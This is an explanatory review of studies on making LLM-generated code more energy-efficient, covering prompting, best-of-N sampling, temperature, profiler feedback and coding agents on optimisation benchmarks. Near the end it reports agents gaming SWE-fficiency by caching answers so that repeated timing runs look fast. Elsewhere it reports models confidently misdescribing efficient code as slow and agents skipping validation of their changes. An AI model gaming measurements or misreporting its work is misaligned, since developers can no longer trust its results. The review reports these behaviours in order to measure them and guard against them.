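The team then tested these eight prompts on ten models and 878 problems, in Python and C++. They compared energy on the 537 Python problems and 607 C++ problems that every model solved with every prompt. The table shows the percentage change in energy relative to the standard prompt, with Rekhi and colleagues' prompt numbers in brackets.

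| Prompt | Screening | Python | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, then a second turn (20) | −45 | −25 | −1 |
| Expert role, guidelines, 11 paired examples (11) | −36 | −22 | −9 |
| Guidelines (4) | −35 | −21 | −16 |
| Expert role, 3 paired examples, then a second turn (21) | −49 | −20 | −12 |
| Standard prompt, then a second turn (13) | −36 | −14 | −17 |
| Senior-engineer role, 3 paired examples (18) | −34 | −14 | −16 |
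| Expert role, 3 paired examples (10) | −39 | −11 | −16 |
| Senior-engineer role (12) | −44 | −9 | −15 |

Every average went down, which is better evidence for prompting than the earlier studies provide. But the average saving in Python was 17 percent, down from 40 percent in the screening. The senior-engineer role, third best in the screening, came last in the full Python test.

The screening overestimated the savings for two reasons. Each measured saving combined the real effect of a prompt with luck, such as whether a model wrote one very wasteful program, so choosing the best eight of 21 prompts favoured lucky ones. The choice of models also raised the estimate. In the full Python test, Granite and MiniMax M3 were among the three models that gained most, with savings of up to 50 and 28 percent, while Kimi gained at most 8 percent.

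The averages also give more weight to models whose code uses more energy, because Rekhi and colleagues added up the energy for all ten models before calculating the change. With prompt 20, total Python energy fell by 25 percent, but most models saved 11 percent or less, and GPT-OSS-120B used 33 percent more. A simple average of the ten changes is a saving of roughly 12 percent. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Granite saved 38 and 50 percent, and they probably also accounted for much of the total energy before the prompt was added.

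### One model behind the C++ savings

The C++ savings came almost entirely from Granite. Its energy fell by up to 57 percent with nearly all the prompts, but by only 4 percent with prompt 20. The total for all ten models fell by about 16 percent with most prompts and by 1 percent with prompt 20.

This is what would happen if only Granite's energy use had changed and Granite had used about 28 percent of the total under the standard prompt. A 57 percent cut in Granite's energy use would then lower the total by 16 percent, and a 4 percent cut would lower it by 1 percent. Granite had probably written a few very wasteful C++ programs, which almost any change of wording replaced. The results by difficulty support this. The combined C++ savings reached 25 percent on medium-difficulty problems but no more than 2.5 percent on hard ones, and easy problems used slightly more energy.

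No prompt changed the energy use of C++ code from Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra, MiniMax M3 or Muse Glimmer 30B by as much as 2 percent. Differences this small are hard to tell from measurement noise. Most prompts slightly raised the energy use of code from four other models, and one prompt raised it by 21 percent for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

One possible reason C++ changed so little is that the newer models already write C++ programs that are about as efficient as they can manage. The compiler, running with its usual optimisations, may also have removed smaller inefficiencies from all the programs. The measurements may have hidden some of the improvement too. Rekhi and colleagues built a separate C++ program for each of the 100 test cases, so every measurement included 100 program start-ups, and a better method saves little on a short test.

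### Which problems and prompts gave savings

In Python, the prompts saved only 1 to 3 percent of energy on easy problems, but up to 28 percent on medium ones and 33 percent on hard ones. Savings were largest, at 46 and 47 percent, on greedy problems, where a program repeatedly takes the best immediate choice, and on problems that operate on individual bits. Most prompts saved no energy on binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list, and one raised energy use by 8 percent. Islam and colleagues had also found extreme waste in generated code for bit operations, among other areas, so prompting seems to help most where a model's usual answer is poor.

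Rekhi and colleagues draw a somewhat different conclusion, suggesting that several models can already write efficient code but do so consistently only when asked. If that were the main explanation, the newest models should have improved clearly when asked, yet GPT-5.6 Terra saved at most 5 percent in Python. But its usual programs may already have been close to the best it could write. Comparing its programs with expert solutions could separate these explanations, because a large remaining gap would show that the model had room to improve and the request had not helped.

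Only four prompts lowered the energy use of Python code from all ten models, and all four included paired examples of efficient and inefficient code. Prompt 12, which had no paired examples, raised energy use by 9 percent for Claude 4.5 Haiku. In *TRACE* (2025), a test of models that translate programs between languages, examples of efficient translations also gave the most consistent gains. Examples may work better than general advice because they show the model what an efficient program looks like. More examples did not always help. Prompt 11, with eleven pairs, beat the prompts with three pairs in Python but did worse in C++.

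Models also differ in how they respond to a plain request for efficient code. In *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation*, Zhang and Kothari (2025) tested six models on 202 LeetCode problems on which slow methods often exceed the time limit. They added a sentence to the prompt asking for better time complexity, meaning a running time that grows more slowly with the size of the input. The sentence helped several of the models but did little for Llama-3.3.

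### Correctness and the energy of the prompt itself

The comparison by Rekhi and colleagues can't show whether asking for efficiency makes code less reliable. They kept only problems that all the models solved with every prompt, and they don't report pass rates for each prompt. If a prompt caused a model to fail on a problem, that problem was dropped from the energy comparison and the failure didn't count against the prompt. The filter also removed more of the hard problems, keeping 76 percent of the easy Python problems but only 42 percent of the hard ones.

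Rekhi and colleagues also note that their prompts used far more tokens than the standard one, and their savings do not account for inference energy. Emami and colleagues' measurements give a rough idea of how much energy a second turn adds. Their models used 870 to 6,430 joules per problem for a first answer and five revisions, or about 145 to 1,070 joules per answer if all six used the same amount. A second turn that used that much and cut a program's energy by 20 percent, from 0.25 to 0.20 joules per run, would break even after roughly 3,000 to 21,000 runs.

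### Asking again without a measurement

A second turn gives the model a complete program to improve, but no information about how that program runs. In *On Evaluating the Efficiency of Source Code Generated by LLMs*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a plain request made GPT-4's programs for medium-difficulty LeetCode problems 1.07 times as fast on average, and a second turn made them 1.16 times as fast. Both averages come from only 12 problems, and the team counted any revision that failed or ran slower as a speedup of 1, so the averages could not show harm. For example, if two programs take equally long and revision halves one's run time but doubles the other's, this rule gives an average speedup of 1.5, although their total run time has increased.

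Rekhi and colleagues counted revisions that made programs worse. After a second turn on the standard prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's Python programs used 74 percent more energy, and 109 percent more on medium-difficulty problems. The baseline was the same programs before revision, so the revisions must have caused the increase. In C++, guidelines alone cut total energy use across all ten models by 16 percent, but adding a second turn reduced the saving to 1 percent.

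Models are also less successful at optimising their own programs than human-written ones. In *Multi-level Code Optimization via Mixture of Prompts* (2026), prompts with examples optimised 33.7 percent of human-written programs in one test set, but only 19.5 percent of programs that the same model had written. A model revising its own program draws on the same knowledge it used to write it.

Without measurements, a model may also keep changing a program that needs no changes. Wilson, Kaiser and Musau (2026), in *Efficiency Hallucination*, gave nine models five LeetCode solutions that already used the best method and five deliberately slow versions of them. When they asked for faster code, every model edited every program. One of the good solutions removed repeated values from a list. Gemini 3.5 Flash described it as slow because it copied part of the list, which the program never did, and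 confidently offered a replacement.

The team then told the models to edit only if they were more than 90 percent confident of a speedup, and otherwise to answer that the code was already optimal. The models left 20 of the 45 good programs alone and still edited all 45 slow ones. Individual models ranged from GPT-5.4 mini, which left all five good programs alone, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which edited all five.

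This is a small pilot study, and the original request gave the models no option to leave the code unchanged, which partly explains why they edited everything. Wilson and colleagues also did not time the edited code, so some of the edits may have made it slightly faster. The models still called their changes improvements without running either version.

A developer can put some of the missing information in the prompt. In the pair-sum example, the better program depends on whether the list has more or fewer than about 80 numbers. The developer can tell the model that the list usually has 20 numbers, which identifies the case in a way that words such as "efficient" do not. Finding the exact crossover point requires running both programs. Measuring GPT-OSS-120B's programs before and after the second turn, and keeping whichever used less energy, would have avoided the 74 percent increase.

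## Sampling many programs and keeping the most efficient

Keeping the better of two programs is the smallest case of best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N programs for the same request, tests discard the incorrect ones, and measurement identifies the most efficient of the rest. The method works only if the programs differ, so people often discuss it together with temperature and confuse two claims. One is that changing the temperature makes the average program more efficient. The other is that sampling many programs and keeping the best yields an efficient one, regardless of how the average changes.

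The pair-sum example shows how they differ. There, the model gave the lookup table a score of 2 and the loop a score of 1. Suppose another model reverses these scores, and all programs from both models are correct.

| Temperature | Average joules per run, model that prefers the table | Average joules per run, model that prefers the loop | Chance that ten programs from the loop-preferring model include a table |
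|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 72% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 96% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 99% |

Raising the temperature makes the average program less efficient if the model's most likely method is efficient, and more efficient if that method is wasteful. These effects could cancel over many problems, but keeping the most efficient of several samples still saves energy. At temperature 1, the loop-preferring model averages 0.73 joules per run, but a developer who draws ten programs and measures them will almost always find one that uses 0.008.

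### Temperature and the average program

Before their break-even study, Coignion, Quinton and Rouvoy (2024), in *A Performance Study of LLM-Generated Code on Leetcode*, tested how temperature affects the speed of generated code. They had 18 models write Python programs for 204 LeetCode problems from 2023, which were too recent to be in most of the models' training data. Seventeen of the models wrote ten programs per problem at each of six temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. GitHub Copilot, whose temperature users cannot change, wrote ten per problem at its default. LeetCode's judge checked the programs for correctness, and the team then timed those that passed on much larger inputs, most of them with more than 100,000 elements.

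Temperature had a correlation of 0.05 with running time and 0.41 with the spread of running times. Higher temperatures therefore produced programs with more varied running times, but not faster ones on average. Coignion and colleagues suggest that a high temperature could help a developer who samples many programs to find a fast one, but they did not test this.

The evidence is thin because the models were weak. Of 210,120 programs, only 7,481 were usable, and only 24 problems had at least ten valid programs from at least ten models. The team also dropped 4,863 programs that ran for more than ten seconds, about two for every three they kept. Some of those were probably incorrect, but if a higher temperature produces more very slow programs, an average that excludes them would miss that effect.

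Later work has added little on this point. The Code Llama experiment on the Raspberry Pi also found almost no effect of temperature, but it used one program per setting. In a pilot experiment by Emami and colleagues, temperatures above 0.5 made answers longer and raised inference energy without making the code more efficient. No one seems to have repeated the LeetCode study with current models.

Developers can no longer choose the temperature for many of those models. Rua and colleagues wanted to run all 13 models in PerfArena at temperature 0 but could do so for only two, Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, accept only the default temperature. Google's and DeepSeek's services ignored the setting for the models tested. Developers can still sample many programs from these models because the default settings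 leave some randomness, but they have to increase the variety in other ways, such as changing the prompt.

### How many programs to draw

If a share p of a model's correct programs use the efficient method, the chance that N correct programs include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With one efficient program in five, ten programs give 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. The chance depends heavily on p:

| Correct programs drawn | p = 20% | p = 5% | p = 1% |
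|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | over 99% | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | over 99% | 99% | 63% |

N is the number of correct programs, not the number of attempts. If only 60 percent of attempts pass the tests and 20 percent of those are efficient, 12 percent of attempts are both correct and efficient. Ten attempts then have a 72 percent chance of producing at least one such program, compared with 89 percent if every attempt were correct.

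Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, work out which problems gain most from a given number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, one more attempt after N adds roughly −ln(1 − p) × (1 − p)^N to the chance of at least one success. For a given N, this gain is largest on problems where −1/ln(1 − p) equals N. They apply this to correct answers, but it holds for any property that each attempt has with the same probability, such as using an efficient method. For ten attempts, the gain peaks at a p of about 10 percent and is still more than a third of the peak between roughly 2 and 27 percent. A model that writes the efficient method more often than 27 percent of the time hardly needs ten attempts, while one that writes it much less than 2 percent of the time needs more than ten.

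The formula also needs the value of p for the specific problem, which can differ from the average across problems. For example, a model might write efficient code in 20 percent of its attempts because it always does so on a fifth of the problems and never on the others. Ten attempts per problem would then still give efficient code on only a fifth of the problems.

Qiu and colleagues found a similar result on ENAMEL. They identified 20 problems that need a better algorithm and 75 that need a better implementation, such as a clever use of a built-in function. The table shows the expected best efficiency score among 1, 10 and 100 attempts, where a score of 1 matches the human expert.

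| Model | Algorithm problems: 1 / 10 / 100 attempts | Implementation problems: 1 / 10 / 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.12 / 0.30 / 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.51 / 0.63 |
| Phind Code Llama V2 | 0.19 / 0.35 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.57 / 0.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.25 / 0.31 / 0.36 | 0.40 / 0.50 / 0.55 |

After 100 attempts, ChatGPT had a correct program for 95 percent of the algorithm problems, but its score was still less than half the expert's. It kept producing correct programs that used slower methods. Implementation tricks were easier to find by sampling than faster algorithms were, probably because a model can produce a trick by chance when it writes the same algorithm in many slightly different ways.

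Selection also gains little when the samples are nearly identical. Across all 142 problems, Llama 3 70B's score rose from 0.44 with one attempt to 0.58 with 100, while the weaker Code Llama 34B's rose from 0.23 to 0.71. Llama 3 70B seems to have written similar programs each time. Part of Code Llama's gain, however, came from solving more problems, 93 percent instead of 41, since an unsolved problem scores zero. Dividing each score by the share solved gives its working programs an average of 0.56 of the expert's level with one attempt and 0.76 with 100.

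Duplicate programs can also come from the service rather than the model. Coignion and colleagues noticed that Copilot's servers stored earlier answers and returned nearly identical programs within one session, so they restarted the editor plugin before every request.

For current models, the closest evidence comes from PerfArena, where each task had 13 programs, each from a different model. GPT-6 Astra's LeetCode programs took 1.73 times as long to run as the fastest of the 13, so keeping the fastest would have cut running time by about 42 percent compared with using Astra's, or about 34 percent on the demanding programs. Thirteen attempts by Astra alone would probably save less, since programs from different models are likely to vary more than repeated attempts by one model. Writing the LeetCode programs cost $105 for all 13 models and $7.55 for Astra alone.

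### From many drafts to one program

1. Send the request N times, so that each program is a fresh attempt.
2. Run every program on the tests and discard those that fail.
3. Measure the survivors on one machine, with the same realistic inputs, in shuffled order.
4. Keep the one that uses the least energy. If several are within the margin of error, treat them as tied and choose the most readable.
5. Measure the winner again, together with the program it would replace, and report only the new readings.

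The tests in step 2 have to be stricter than usual, because selecting for low energy favours programs that skip part of the work. If 2 percent of a model's programs are wrong in this way but still pass the tests, a sample of 50 has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one, which will probably be selected. PerfArena's tree programs, which calculated their counts without building any trees, would have beaten every program that built them.

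Sampling also depends on good tests to improve correctness. *DOCE* (Li, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) drew 50 programs per problem from Code Llama 7B. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, a program picked at random was correct 30 percent of the time. Discarding programs that failed a few trial tests raised this to 60 percent. Choosing the remaining program whose outputs agreed most with the others' raised it to 70 percent. At least one of the 50 programs was correct for 76 percent of the problems, which is the upper limit for any method of choosing among them.

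Developers often have only a few tests, and asking a model to write more does not necessarily help. In *S* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), selecting programs with model-written tests did no better on average than selecting them with the problem's own few examples, because the models often got the expected output wrong. It worked better to have a model write an input on which two candidates might behave differently, run both on it, and let the model judge the real outputs. This raised the average share of problems solved from 53.8 to 57.5 percent.

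Step 5 is necessary because the lowest of many noisy readings is probably too low. If ten programs all use 1 joule, and single readings have a standard deviation of 2.8 percent, which is typical of PerfArena's LeetCode measurements, the lowest of the ten readings will average about 0.957 joules. Selection then appears to save 4.3 percent, though it saves nothing. With 100 programs, the false saving grows to about 7 percent. A new reading of the selected program averages 1 joule.

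Noisier timing makes this much worse. Rua and colleagues submitted each program to LeetCode's judge five times, and the slowest reading was typically 1.26 times the fastest, and 8.5 times in the worst case. That suggests a standard deviation of around 10 percent, enough to make the best of ten identical programs look about 15 percent faster. LeetCode's times also correlated weakly with Coignion and colleagues' own measurements (0.28 on average). The site's speed ranking shifted too, placing Copilot's programs ahead of 77 percent of submissions on a first test but only 54 percent after the team had submitted the other models' programs.

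### How sample counts and temperature affect correctness

Researchers have studied repeated attempts far more for correctness than for efficiency. In tests by Li, Cao and colleagues on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, the share of problems with at least one correct program rose by a similar amount each time the number of attempts doubled. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, that share rose by more than 35 percentage points between 1 attempt and 64. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, it rose from 50 percent with 1 attempt to 80 percent with 32, then levelled off.

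The best temperature differs between studies. Li, Cao and colleagues found that temperatures from 0.2 to 0.7 helped and higher ones did not, while Li, Fernandes and colleagues got their best results at 1.6 to 1.8 on short problems and 1.2 to 1.4 on contest problems. This may be partly because only Li, Fernandes and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which limited each choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability. This removes many of the absurd tokens that a high temperature would otherwise allow.

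Another explanation, from Orly and colleagues, is that the best temperature depends on the number of attempts. They tested four models on code, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. Either the model answered correctly at temperature 0 and did worse as the temperature rose, or it failed at temperature 0, did best at some higher temperature, and got worse beyond that.

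Because questions differ in their best temperature, spreading the attempts over several temperatures can help. The best possible mix beat any single fixed temperature by about 10 percent for some numbers of attempts, but most of that advantage disappeared when the team chose the single temperature to suit the number of attempts. Splitting ten attempts between two specialised temperatures leaves only five for each question's best one, so it helps only if a question's chance of success at its best temperature is more than twice its chance at a compromise temperature. Nobody has drawn comparable numbers of programs and timed them, so it is unknown whether the same holds for finding efficient programs.

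When the temperature is fixed, changing the examples in the prompt can vary the programs. Li, Cao and colleagues gave each attempt a different solved problem as an example. Examples that used the same technique as the new problem, such as dynamic programming, helped two of three models once there were at least four or eight attempts. Examples chosen for similar wording mostly did not help.

### What the extra programs cost

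Every additional program uses inference energy, even if it isn't selected. *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of using SLMs and Prompt Engineering* (Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) measured this with small models that developers can run on their own machines, comparing six ways of prompting on two sets of short Python problems. With chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, a single answer solved 63.9 percent of problems and used about 1,320 joules. When each model wrote five such answers and a vote chose among them, 65.8 percent of problems were solved, using about 6,500 joules. That is 4.9 times as much energy, and roughly 286,000 extra joules for each additional problem solved.

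The poor return comes partly from the vote, which will usually reject a correct program if the other four are wrong, even though testing would find it. Testing candidates doubled Code Llama 7B's success rate in the *DOCE* experiment, though with 50 candidates instead of five. Voting is even less suited to finding efficient programs, because the efficient method may well be rare among the candidates.

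The number of programs worth sampling depends on how often the chosen program will run. Suppose each attempt uses 1,320 joules and one program in five uses the table, which saves 0.992 joules per run over the loop. The second attempt has a 0.8 × 0.2 chance of being the first to use the table, so it lowers the expected energy by 0.159 joules per run and recovers the energy it used after about 8,300 runs. The tenth attempt lowers the expected energy by only 0.027 joules per run and needs about 50,000 runs to do the same. The best number of attempts would be two for a program that runs 10,000 times and 13 for one that runs 100,000 times.

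A developer who knows how much energy an efficient program should use can sample programs one at a time and stop at the first that meets this target. If one in five programs meets it, this takes five attempts on average. Unlike sampling a fixed batch, it avoids generating more programs after one succeeds.

### Searching from the best program so far

When a model makes independent attempts from the same request, each has the same small chance of finding a rare program. In evolutionary search, the model instead writes a set of programs, a test scores them, and the best ones go into the next request as parents for new versions.

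Suppose an efficient program needs two improvements, and each appears in one attempt in ten. Both appear in one attempt in a hundred, so the chance that at least one of 44 independent attempts has both is only 36 percent. If the developer draws 22 programs, keeps one that has either improvement, and asks for 22 revisions of it, the chance rises to about 89 percent. This assumes that the revisions preserve the first improvement and that each improvement saves energy by itself. Sorting a list, for example, doesn't save energy unless the program then uses a method that needs sorted data, so a search that keeps only the lowest-energy programs may discard the sorted version before a revision adds that method.

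Coignion and colleagues' break-even study gives the clearest numbers on selecting programs by measured energy. Its evolutionary search roughly halved the programs' energy use, but producing each optimised program took about 140 times as much energy as generating a single answer in Al Mamun and colleagues' study. For most of the break-even study's small tasks, the optimised programs would not quickly save that much energy.

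*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) replaced single requests with agents that keep working on a program and run their own experiments on it before submitting it for scoring. On two tasks that involved designing problem-solving rules, with three models, these agents found better programs than the same system without experiments. They also matched the rival systems' final quality with far fewer scored candidates, though at a similar total cost. The scores measured how well the programs solved the task, not how much energy they used. Scoring fewer candidates could help more when the score is energy use, because measuring each program's energy takes many repeated runs.

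## Returning measurements to the model for revision

Evolutionary search uses measurements to choose which programs the model will revise, but the prompt may not include the reason a program scored badly. A feedback loop adds this information by running the program under a profiler, which records where the program uses time, memory or energy. The next prompt then includes this profile.

### The loop, step by step

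1. The model writes a program from a description of the task.
2. A controlling script runs the program on a set of open tests, which the model may see. If the program fails, the model gets the error and a chance to repair it.
3. The script runs the program again under a profiler.
4. The model receives the task, the tests, its program and the profile, with a request for a more efficient version.
5. The script tests the revision and keeps the earlier program if the revision fails.
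6. The script measures the revision and returns to step 3, until it reaches a limit on rounds or cost.

Researchers then check the final program with hidden tests that the model has never seen.

### One profile of the pair-sum program

Suppose the model has written the all-pairs program, and the test is a list of 10,000 numbers with the matching pair at the end. On the imaginary machine used earlier, the profile would look like this:

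| Part of the program | Times it runs | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the first number of a pair | 9,999 | 0.01 |
| Add a later number and compare with the target | 49,995,000 | 50 |
| Return the pair | 1 | under 0.001 |

A request for efficient code gives the model only a goal, while the profile shows which line to change and how often it runs. Here the line runs 49,995,000 times, which is the number of pairs in a list of 10,000, so the model can infer both the method's flaw and the size of the input. On a very short list, where checking every pair is faster, the profile would show only a few dozen runs. The profile does not contain the fix, so the model still has to know the table method.

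Suppose the model does switch to the table. The revision passes the tests, and the new profile shows 19,999 table operations taking 0.4 milliseconds.

In the second round, the model might rewrite the program to put every number in the table first and then go through the list again to look for partners. This also takes 19,999 table operations on the test list, so the measurement does not change. But if the target is 100 and the list contains a single 50, the new program finds that 50 in the table and pairs it with itself. Unless a test covers this case, the loop can replace a correct program with a wrong one that is no faster.

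### EffiLearner's line-by-line profiles

The standard version of the loop comes from *EffiLearner* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2024), which used two Python tools to record the running time and memory use of every line, added up over all the open tests, and had each model revise its programs for five rounds. In one task, the program had to find the only number in a list that did not appear twice. The first program counted the occurrences of each number by scanning the whole list, and that line took 30.9 of the program's 31.2 milliseconds. The revision combined all the numbers with a bitwise operation that cancels equal pairs, and took 0.11 milliseconds.

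Average gains on EffiBench were much smaller. Programs from the six commercial models in the main comparison ran 7 to 22 percent faster after revision, but still took 1.9 to 2.5 times as long as the human solutions. There is almost no evidence for the largest reported gain, an 87 percent cut in running time for StarCoder2-15B. The comparison covers only problems with a correct program both before and after revision, and the model solved seven of the 1,000 problems before and four after.

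The team also varied what the model received. The table shows the average running time in seconds.

| Information given to the model | Code Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| A request to improve the code | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Total time and memory use | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Memory use of each line | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Running time of each line | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Time and memory use of each line | 0.47 | 0.28 |

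The combined profile did best for both models, but for GPT-3.5 Turbo the totals alone cut running time more than either line-by-line record alone. The benefit of line-by-line detail is clearer for Code Llama, but that model solved only about 78 problems, so a few very slow revisions could account for the 0.79.

Code Llama made most of its gain in the first round, which cut its time to 0.48 seconds. The next four rounds saved only another 0.01 seconds. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved more gradually, from 0.36 to 0.33 seconds in the first round and to 0.28 by the fifth, though nearly all of its saving in peak memory came in the first round. A short program often has one bottleneck, and little remains to improve after the model removes it.

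The choice of tests also matters, because a profile shows only how a program behaves on the inputs it was run with. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) ran EffiLearner with different sets of tests and got the largest improvements from those designed to make programs run slowly.

EffiLearner measured time and memory, not energy. Emami and colleagues used the same loop in their break-even study, where most of the revised programs used more energy than the human solutions.

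### PerfCodeGen's slowest test

*PerfCodeGen* (Peng, Gotmare and colleagues, 2024) returns much less detail to the model. It first asks the model to repair programs that failed a test, then to speed up the correct ones. It runs each result 12 times on every test, drops the fastest and slowest readings, and averages the rest. It then gives the model the test that took longest and asks it to optimise for that test.

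The score was the share of problems on which a model's program ran at least 10 percent faster than the reference solution. With one attempt per problem, GPT-3.5's first programs reached this threshold on 16.0 percent of HumanEval. The reported percentages fit a set of 162 problems, which implies 26 successes for the first programs, 31 after a plain request to optimise, 35 after the model learned whether its revision was faster, and 36 after it saw the slowest test. The one-problem difference between the last two is too small to show that the slowest test is better feedback than a simple "faster" or "slower". On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, showing the model the slowest test led to 108 successes out of 229, compared with 101 for the plain request.

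Some of the reference solutions were easy to beat. One MBPP solution adds up cubes in a loop, where GPT-4 used a formula. APPS is a harder set with more than 25 human solutions per problem on average. On it, GPT-4's programs were at least 10 percent faster than the fastest human solution for 0.3 percent of problems without the feedback loop and 0.6 percent with it.

### How revisions go wrong

Some programs stop working after revision. In EffiLearner, Code Llama 34B lost about 5 of the 135 programs that had worked before revision, and StarCoder2-15B lost 3 of 7. These are fairer measures than the share of all problems solved, which fell by 0 to 0.5 percentage points, a loss Huang, Dai and colleagues consider small. The loop checked revisions only on the open tests, which missed some unusual inputs.

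Other revisions still work but run slower. According to Emami and colleagues, EffiLearner replaces the current program with any revision that passes the open tests, whether or not it is faster. PerfCodeGen's evaluation also didn't check whether revisions were faster, and with one attempt per problem, Llama 3 70B's success rate on MBPP fell from 18.9 to 17.1 percent. Peng, Gotmare and colleagues point out that timing both versions and keeping the faster one would prevent such losses, but they left this check out to make their evaluation stricter.

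Revision can also make no meaningful difference. One EffiLearner program already used binary search, and revising it cut the running time from 1.2 to 1.1 milliseconds. Running times this short can vary by that much between runs.

### SysLLMatic and larger programs

A program with hundreds of thousands of lines does not fit in a prompt, so a revision loop must first select which parts to show the model. SysLLMatic, the 2025 system by Peng, Gupte and colleagues, uses a sampling profiler, which interrupts the running program at regular intervals and records which function is active. The 50 functions with the most samples become candidates. For each one, the model chooses suitable entries from the system's catalogue of optimisations and rewrites the code. The model then compares measurements from before and after the rewrite and tries once more. The system skips code that no test reaches.

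The table shows how many times faster and more energy-efficient the programs became on average. The team used GPT-4o on the two smaller sets and GPT-4.1 on the applications.

| Test set | Speed | Energy efficiency | Energy efficiency improved by at least 10% | Passed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164 short C++ problems | 1.69× | 2.04× | 19.5% | 88% |
| 5 scientific programs in Java | 1.55× | 1.51× | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
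| 5 Java applications, 8,000 to 400,000 lines | 1.54× | 1.24× | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Few programs improved, which is not clear from the averages. Most of the applications' energy saving came from the parallel version of BioJava, a toolkit for analysing biological sequences. That version ran 3.62 times faster but used more than twice as many processor cycles. It probably saved energy only because the machine spent less time drawing idle power, so a measurement that excluded idle power would show a smaller saving, and perhaps none.

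Passing the tests did not guarantee that the code still worked. Peng, Gupte and colleagues read through the revisions and found that one of the 145 passing C++ programs no longer contained its main function. PMD, a tool that checks Java source code, passed all its tests but gave wrong output for 2 of 601 files. The tests for GraphChi, another application, covered only 26 percent of the branches in the code the model had changed.

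The amount of code the model is given also affects correctness. When the team gave it single functions from the scientific programs, 60 percent of the results were correct, but all were correct when it was given the whole class around each function, because the class included what other code relied on.

The catalogue helped only on the five large applications. Without it, their energy efficiency improved by a factor of 1.03, and one gave incorrect results. On the scientific programs, energy efficiency improved by a factor of 3.05 without the catalogue and 1.50 with it, apparently because the catalogue steered the model toward narrower changes, such as unrolling loops, when the model might otherwise have spread the work over several cores.

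The team also ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex by itself on the applications, using a newer model, GPT-5.2-Codex. Codex changed only one to four files per application, finished in under nine minutes and improved energy efficiency by a factor of 1.08, the same as the compiler.

### Agents on whole repositories

A coding agent can open files, run commands and test its own changes, so it can carry out the whole loop of measuring and revising itself. Two benchmarks measure how well agents do this on real software. GSO has 102 tasks from ten Python projects, and SWE-fficiency has 498 from nine. In each task, the agent receives a project's code and a slow script, and has to change the code so that the script runs faster without breaking anything. Both benchmarks compare the agent's speedup with a human expert's.

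At first, agents solved under 5 percent of the 102 tasks and achieved less than 0.23 of the expert's speedup on the 498 tasks, according to 2025 results collected in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026). *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) concludes that agents still fall short mainly in matching the expert's speed.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfAgent*, found three reasons why agents fall short at optimizing code. Agents often use a profiler that measures only Python code and misses time spent in the compiled C code underneath. They also stop after the first modest speedup and test their changes too narrowly. PerfAgent gives the agent a short summary from a profiler that covers compiled code, keeps it working for up to five submissions, and runs the project tests that its changes affect. It then returns the fastest correct version.

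The table shows how often GPT-5.1 reached at least 95 percent of the expert's speedup with correct code, excluding solutions that cheated. The second column covers a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks.

| Agent | GSO (%) | SWE-fficiency sample (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, a general-purpose agent | 19.6 | 26 |
| Codex | 17.7 | 39 |
| Loop that returns the running time | 29.4 | 46 |
| Loop that returns the running time and test results | 20.6 | 46 |
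| Loop that returns the running time and a profile | 34.4 | 57 |
| PerfAgent, which returns all three | 39.2 | 74 |

Giving the agent test results without a profile lowered its GSO scores. More of its solutions were correct (96 percent instead of 91), but fewer achieved even a 1.2-fold speedup, so it probably made safer changes. With a profile, the agent could attempt larger changes and use the tests to fix them. Explaining in the prompt how to use the profiler worked less well than running it. With those instructions, GPT-5.1 matched the expert on only 16.7 percent of GSO tasks.

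Feedback also did better than repeated sampling. Deng and colleagues ran OpenHands five times per task and chose the best result using the hidden tests, which a real developer would not have. This matched the expert on 26.5 percent of GSO tasks at $11.01 per task, while PerfAgent reached 39.2 percent at $2.88.

Later rounds helped much more here than in EffiLearner. The average speedup on GSO rose from 2.5 after the first submission to 6.4 after the fifth. In one task, the agent had to speed up a text-replacement function in the NumPy library. Its first two versions, which added shortcuts for simple cases, were 1.40 and 2.36 times as fast as the original. The profile still showed most of the time going into creating a separate object for each piece of text, so the agent wrote a dedicated C routine and reached 5.56. The fourth and fifth versions reached 5.87 and 5.85. In a large program, removing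 one bottleneck exposes the next, and each new profile shows where it is.

Agents also exploited the measurement. SWE-fficiency measures a script's speed by running it repeatedly, so an agent can store the answer on the first run and return it on the rest. When the loop returned only running times, 18 of the agent's 100 solutions were hacks, mostly of this kind. Timing only the first run cut the number to three. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) also warns against using raw speedup as a score, and finds that no combination of agent and model was best on every task.

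GPT-5.1 came out in late 2025, and much stronger models have followed, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now. The feedback helped weaker models less. The openly available Kimi K2 matched the expert on 5.9 percent of GSO tasks with PerfAgent and 3.9 percent without. Outside benchmarks, agents often skip the measurement. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a comparison in which 45.7 percent of 324 performance changes proposed by agents described how the agent had validated them, compared with 63.6 percent of 83 changes proposed by people.

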